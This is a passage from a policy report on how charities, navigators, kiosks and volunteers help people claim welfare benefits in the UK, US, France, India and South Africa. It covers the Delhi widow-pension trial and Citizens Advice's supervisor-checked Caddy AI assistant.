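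The service seems to have helped nearly as many people per year after the announcement as before it, roughly 165,000 compared with 180,000. It had supported over half a million people by January 2022 and over 1.1 million by September 2025, a figure the minister Stephen Timms gave Parliament in *Department for Work and Pensions* (Timms, 2025). These figures are rounded, and the pandemic had already disrupted face-to-face help in the earlier period. They also don't show whether people who cannot manage a phone call now get help at a jobcentre or go without.

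One advantage Jobcentre staff have over a charity is that they work for the department that holds the claim. Under DWP's *Help to Claim* guidance, Citizens Advice cannot access the claimant's account or journal or change anything for her. On the phone, she has to describe her screen to the adviser. The adviser can help her prepare for the identity check but cannot complete it, and cannot help with a mandatory reconsideration after her first full payment.

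A first payment usually comes about five weeks after the claim. If the tax authority's data wrongly shows a claimant earning wages in her fourth month, she is too late for Help to Claim and has to find an adviser with other funding. The limits on advisers' access to her account protect her, since an adviser who can't open it can't redirect her payments or leak her messages. But these limits work better for helping people submit correct claims than for getting wrong decisions corrected.

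The government still supports Help to Claim. Churchill (2024), then employment minister, announced up to £38 million for the two years from April 2024. In a June 2026 answer, *Universal Credit* (Timms, 2026), Timms listed Help to Claim among the department's current services. He described help from Citizens Advice and local digital schemes, taken together, as available "online, by phone and face to face", but did not say that Citizens Advice had resumed face-to-face Help to Claim appointments.

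### Paying for the rest of the advice

Charities need other funding to help people with appeals, debt and the other problems that follow a wrong decision. AdviceUK's *Trusted Advice When It Matters* (2026) reports a survey of the network's members, which are independent advice organisations. Of the 188 that responded, 51 percent had turned clients away in the past year for lack of capacity and 48 percent had cut services. Staff at 71 percent worked unpaid hours to meet demand or maintain quality. Only 28 percent of members responded, and those under the most strain may have been more likely to respond, or too busy to.

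AdviceUK also commissioned a poll of 3,014 adults. Among those who had sought free, independent advice, 31 percent had failed to get it, were still waiting or had waited more than a month for at least one problem. Twenty percent found that the service was only online and 19 percent could not get through by phone, obstacles that claimants also face at the agency.

AdviceUK's *Building a National Advice Workforce Strategy* (2026) argues that insecure funding drives experienced advisers into better-paid work. A volunteer on a short course cannot easily replace someone who has spent ten years learning how Universal Credit treats irregular earnings. The Law Gazette reported that the government has promised £20 million for free legal support from October 2026 to March 2029. That is about £8 million a year for problems including debt, eviction and family disputes as well as benefits.

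The courts service, HMCTS, separately pays for help with online court and tribunal forms. It has provided over 12,000 sessions since 2022 and is moving from a single supplier to grants for several organisations. For comparison, the tribunal received 46,000 benefit appeals in three months of 2026, although many of those appellants would not have needed this help.

### Helpers in the United States, France, India and South Africa

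American helpers depend on several budgets. The federal government pays navigators to help people enrol in health insurance, including Medicaid. In 2025, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services cut their yearly grants from $98 million to $10 million. The agency calculated that navigators had enrolled about 92,000 people in insurance plans, at a cost of more than $1,000 each. This calculation leaves out people whom navigators helped with Medicaid or with later problems, such as a missing document.

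States can also pay non-profits to help people apply for food aid, and the federal government shares the cost. Its share of this and other administrative costs fell in October 2026, so states now have to pay more themselves.

Legal aid can do more about a wrong decision because a lawyer can challenge it at a hearing or in court. Much of its funding comes from the Legal Services Corporation, which the Trump administration proposed closing in 2025 but Congress funded for 2026. Organisations that take the corporation's grants may not bring class actions, so their lawyers can win back one client's benefits while the same fault continues to affect other people.

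France has public counters called France services, where staff help people with benefits, pensions, health insurance and tax. The state shares the cost with the town, charity or other body that hosts the counter. France also authorises some professional helpers to act online for a claimant through a state tool called Aidants Connect. The claimant signs a mandate stating which kinds of procedure the helper may carry out and for how long. The helper then uses her own login, which leaves a record of who did what. This lets her send a missing payslip, for example, but not overrule the benefit office.

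In India, many people apply through Common Service Centres, small kiosks whose private operators file online applications and earn fees or commissions. In South Africa, volunteers and community advice offices help people apply for the online-only grant, sometimes on a volunteer's own phone.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Access to the agency's system | Who answers for mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK advice charities | Government, councils and donors | None to Universal Credit accounts under Help to Claim | The charity, through its supervisors |
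| US navigators and legal aid | Federal and state grants, donors | Usually limited to applying or checking progress; lawyers can request the case file | Navigators answer to the funder, lawyers also to their professional regulator |
| French counters and authorised helpers | The state and the host organisation | Can act online under a signed mandate | The helper's employer, with a record of each use |
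| Indian kiosk operators | Claimants' fees and commissions | An operator's portal or the claimant's own account | The operator, if the claimant can prove what happened |
| South African volunteers | Often nobody | The claimant's own application | Often nobody but the claimant |

A claimant who loses money through bad advice has the best chance of redress when an organisation is responsible for the helper. This help also costs more because the organisation has to train, supervise and insure its staff. A rule that only accredited people may help would protect some claimants from bad advice but leave others, such as Dana's father, without help.

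### The Delhi widow-pension trial

A helper may explain a benefit, fill in the form or go with the claimant to see an official. *Perils of the Paperwork* (Gupta, 2017) tested these three kinds of help separately in Delhi. The city pays a pension to poor widows and divorced or abandoned women. At the time, it was 1,500 rupees (about $25) a month, or 70 percent of what a typical resident spent. Two-thirds of eligible women did not receive it.

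An applicant had to complete a three-page form and attach proof of her identity, marital status, bank account and five years' residence. She then had to get her state legislator's signature and take everything to a district office. Less than 1 percent of the women surveyed could complete the application alone, according to J-PAL's *Providing Information and Application Assistance to Improve Social Pension Enrollment in India*.

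Gupta randomly divided 1,257 women from 75 slums into four groups. All of them had the necessary documents or nearly all of them.

| What the women were offered | Number of women | Completed the application |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 292 | 15% |
| Information | 322 | No clear change on average |
| Information and help with the form | 308 | About 21% |
| The same, and company to the legislator's office | 335 | About 26% |

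Information alone prompted many more women to start an application, but only literate women became more likely to finish one. Women who received fuller help learned no more about the scheme than those who received only information, so better knowledge does not explain the extra applications in the two groups with fuller help. Help with the form made the most difference to women without political connections. Having someone accompany them to the legislator's office made the most difference to women who needed their family's permission to go out, whose completion rate rose by 16.6 percentage points.

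Accounts of the trial differ on how much assistance helped illiterate women, who made up 70 percent of the sample. Gupta's paper concluded that help with the form enabled more of them to apply. J-PAL's summary reports that they completed more steps of the application but were no more likely to finish it, probably because nobody went with them to the district office. Batabyal (2026) describes the final version of the study in *Simpler Applications Can Lift Welfare Benefit Uptake* and agrees with Gupta that direct help benefited illiterate women.

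The enrolment results are also less clear. A year later, 15 percent of the women who were offered nothing had the pension. The rate was about 6 points higher both among women who got information and among those who got more help, with no noticeable difference between these two groups. Taken at face value, this would mean that having a helper did not raise enrolment any more than information alone.

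The trial was probably too small to detect an effect on enrolment. Going with women to the legislator's office added 4.4 percentage points to completed applications (10.6 − 6.2). The government accepted about four-fifths of completed applications, so the expected gain in enrolment was about 3.5 points (4.4 × 0.8). With a little over 300 women in each group, a difference would have to be about 6 points to be distinguishable from chance. A fifth of the women offered information or help had joined the scheme before the trial reached them, which made differences even harder to detect.

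Officials rather than software decided these claims, so the trial doesn't show how well a helper can fight a wrong automated decision. It does show a limit of the help, because problems with documents held back many women and Gupta's team did not help them get the papers they lacked. Dana would have the same difficulty if Carla explained her letter perfectly but could not get the old employer to correct its return.

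Gupta called the shortage of reliable helpers a "mediation deficit". In *Online Appendix For “Perils of the Paperwork”*, Gupta (2025) reports that among women in the control group who had obtained a form, 60 percent got it from the legislator's office and only 2 percent from a charity or school. More local politicians may not fill the gap. In *The Limits of Political Representation*, Narasimhan and Weaver studied 1.2 million representatives of very small areas in rural India and found no measurable effect on the help people got with benefit programmes.

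### What can go wrong with a helper

Someone who pays another person R50 to submit their application for South Africa's R370 grant spends the equivalent of about a seventh of the first payment, and doesn't get the fee back if the software refuses the claim. Fees exist in richer countries too. *Social Security Benefits* (Timms, March 2026) records a UK member of Parliament asking for warnings about companies that charge for help claimants can get free. Timms had already told Parliament in *Social Security Benefits* (Timms, February 2026) that there was "no need for claimants to pay".

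This is true where a free adviser has an appointment available. A widow who would lose a day's wages travelling to a free office might sensibly pay a kiosk in her village. A published price and a receipt would protect her better than a ban. A fee also starts to resemble a bribe when the helper claims to know someone in the office. However, Batabyal reports that most failures to get the legislator's signature in Delhi came from incomplete or incorrect documents, not bribery.

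Helpers work around online systems in ways that create new risks. Universal Credit claimants can authorise someone to act for them, but Bond argues that the process is too difficult. It is easier, for example, for a mother to give her daughter the password. The department's records will then show the mother making every entry. If the daughter types a wage into the wrong box, the mother will appear to have given false information and may have trouble proving otherwise.

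A volunteer who enters her own phone number for an applicant without a phone causes a similar problem. The refusal goes to the volunteer, who may have helped fifty people that week, and the deadline for appealing can pass before she finds the right applicant. A separate login like the French one avoids this, but the helper has to register first, which a neighbour lending her phone for ten minutes won't do.

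An intermediary's closeness to the community can help or hurt. Dadihiye, a Somali organisation in west London, told AdviceUK that people come because they know and trust its staff. Others may stay away because they do not want a neighbour to learn about their debts or mental illness. A local organiser might also serve friends first or expect political support in return. In Delhi, applicants seem to have received the signature fairly impartially, but women who knew the legislator found it easier to get the form filled in.

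Helpers also give wrong advice without meaning to. The caseworkers in the Los Angeles chatbot experiment got about half the questions wrong when working alone, though they probably do better when they can look up the rules. Still, if Carla tells Dana that she has 90 days to ask for a hearing but forgets that she must ask within ten to keep her payments, Dana could go without food aid until the decision.

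An agency can also use helpers as a reason to do less. Under DWP guidance, jobcentre staff should consider whether someone can claim with help from a friend, relative or other third party before referring them to the charity's online support. Staff may offer a claim by phone only after other help with the website has failed, or if the claimant insists. Phone claims take up paid employees' time, so a department with long queues has reason to limit them. But if a daughter spends three evenings on her mother's claim, the department records a low-cost online application and nobody records the daughter's time.

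### Caddy and other AI tools for advisers

When a trainee at Citizens Advice doesn't know an answer, they ask a supervisor while the client waits. Caddy is an AI assistant meant to shorten that wait. A group of Citizens Advice charities in Greater Manchester built it, then developed it further with the UK government. The client talks only to the adviser, who types a question into Caddy. Caddy searches the government's website and Citizens Advice's guidance and drafts an answer with links. A supervisor approves, edits or rejects the draft before the adviser can use it.

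In a randomised trial covering over 1,000 calls at six local offices, supervisors passed on 80 percent of the drafts unchanged, usually within four minutes. Stanford Law School's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice* reports that the wait was previously ten minutes. Saving six minutes on each of 1,000 questions would free about 100 hours, or nearly three weeks of one adviser's time.

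Advisers with Caddy were twice as likely to report confidence in their advice and 1.5 times as likely to report resolving the client's problem, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Caddy*. UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant* shows that both figures are based on the advisers' own judgments. Confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, since caseworkers in the Los Angeles experiment could hardly tell an accurate chatbot from an inaccurate one. The published results do not show whether the clients later got the money they were due. The trial's organisers also helped build the tool, so an independent check of a sample of approved answers would be useful.

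The other 20 percent of drafts were not necessarily wrong, because a supervisor might only have wanted to add something. Caddy did worst on vague questions and on specialised welfare and debt cases that its two sources did not cover. AI models have improved a great deal since the trial, which took place before March 2025, so Caddy's failure rate may now be lower. Even with a better model, the adviser would still have to ask Dana to find out that she left the warehouse in March.

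The supervisor's check became a bottleneck in the trial, and some advisers wanted to approve low-risk answers themselves. Citizens Advice was considering this for experienced staff, and hoped to build a bank of vetted answers that would need no further check. Skipping the supervisor's check seems reasonable for a question like where to send a form, but it is riskier when the answer depends on a client's circumstances, because a generally correct rule may not apply to her. The supervisor also takes responsibility for the advice. SCVO's *Building Caddy* (2025) quotes the project's Stuart Pearson explaining that Caddy does not give advice, since a supervisor must validate every response.

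In March 2025, Caddy had no direct funding and relied on people giving up their time. Citizens Advice planned a national launch that year, but expansion has been slower. *Building better frontline services*, which a government web archive captured in July 2026, reports that over 40 offices were using Caddy and more than 70 were waiting, with the eventual aim of reaching all 250.

AI can also save time on paperwork. Money Advice Trust's *Harnessing AI to transform confirmation of advice letters* describes a debt charity's test of a tool that drafts a letter to the client after each conversation. Advisers could send over 45 percent of about 500 letters unchanged, and another 47 percent needed no more than two or three minutes of editing. Letters like these could help someone who leaves an appointment and can't remember which document to send first.

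In AdviceUK's poll, 35 percent of adults had used an AI tool for advice on a problem such as money, benefits or housing, but only 11 percent of those aged 65 and over had. People earning above the median used these tools more than those earning below it. If an advice service and an AI tool disagreed, 47 percent would follow the service and 12 percent the AI. A good chatbot could answer simple questions for Carla, leaving her more time for people like Dana's father who will not use one.

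### Someone inside who can change the record

A helper who understands a mistake can still fail to get it corrected. In July 2026, the MP Julian Lewis told the House of Commons about a chronically ill constituent who had lost Universal Credit (Lewis, 2026, *Business Question*). She had been trying to get an answer from the department for more than a year, and Lewis had been trying for six months, even though an MP has far more influence than most advice workers. The Leader of the House replied that many members shared his frustration.

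In Missouri, the lawyers who could refer applicants straight to the department's lawyers succeeded where phone calls had failed, because their contact was able to act. A judge was also watching the case, so an ordinary charity with the same email address might have had slower replies.

To help Dana, the contact would have to be able to open her file, accept the payslip, correct the wages and keep her payments going in the meantime. Carla would need Dana's written permission to discuss the case. A contact who can only read out the status of a claim would add little to what the phone line offers. It would also help if the post had a shared inbox and a deadline for replies, because an arrangement that depends on one helpful employee ends when she changes jobs.

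One objection is that people with helpers would jump the queue. Suppose 20 caseworkers handle 400 cases a day and the agency moves two of them to a line for advisers. If those two still handle 40 cases a day, the agency handles no more cases in total, and only 18 caseworkers are left for everyone else. The line is worth having if advisers' cases are more urgent, or if they arrive with the right documents and take less time. Carla's referral, with the payslip attached and the mistake identified, might take five minutes instead of the twenty that Dana's own call would take.

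The agency can also use the referrals to find errors that affect other people. If Carla reports four clients with old wages from one employer, and two other charities report nine more, the contact can ask the data team to check everyone who worked there. That could help hundreds of people who have no adviser. It works only if the contact can report a fault to someone with the power to fix it. Front-line staff in New Zealand apparently could not do this when they questioned the missing energy payments.

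Without such a route, helpers rely on persuasion. Kruks-Wisner and Kumar (2026) point out in *Democratizing Bureaucracy* that officials in Jharkhand control access to scarce resources but are not formally answerable to citizens, and often lack the capacity to do more. An experienced local organiser may know which clerk will listen. That knowledge is valuable, but relying on it is also how favouritism starts, and a claimant in the next district may have nobody who knows which clerk to approach.

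An agency could test the effect of a named contact by giving one to a randomly chosen half of its local advice organisations. It would then compare how long wrong decisions took to correct in each half, and how many payments continued in the meantime. It should also measure waiting times for claimants without a helper, because faster service for the organisations' clients could make these claimants wait longer.
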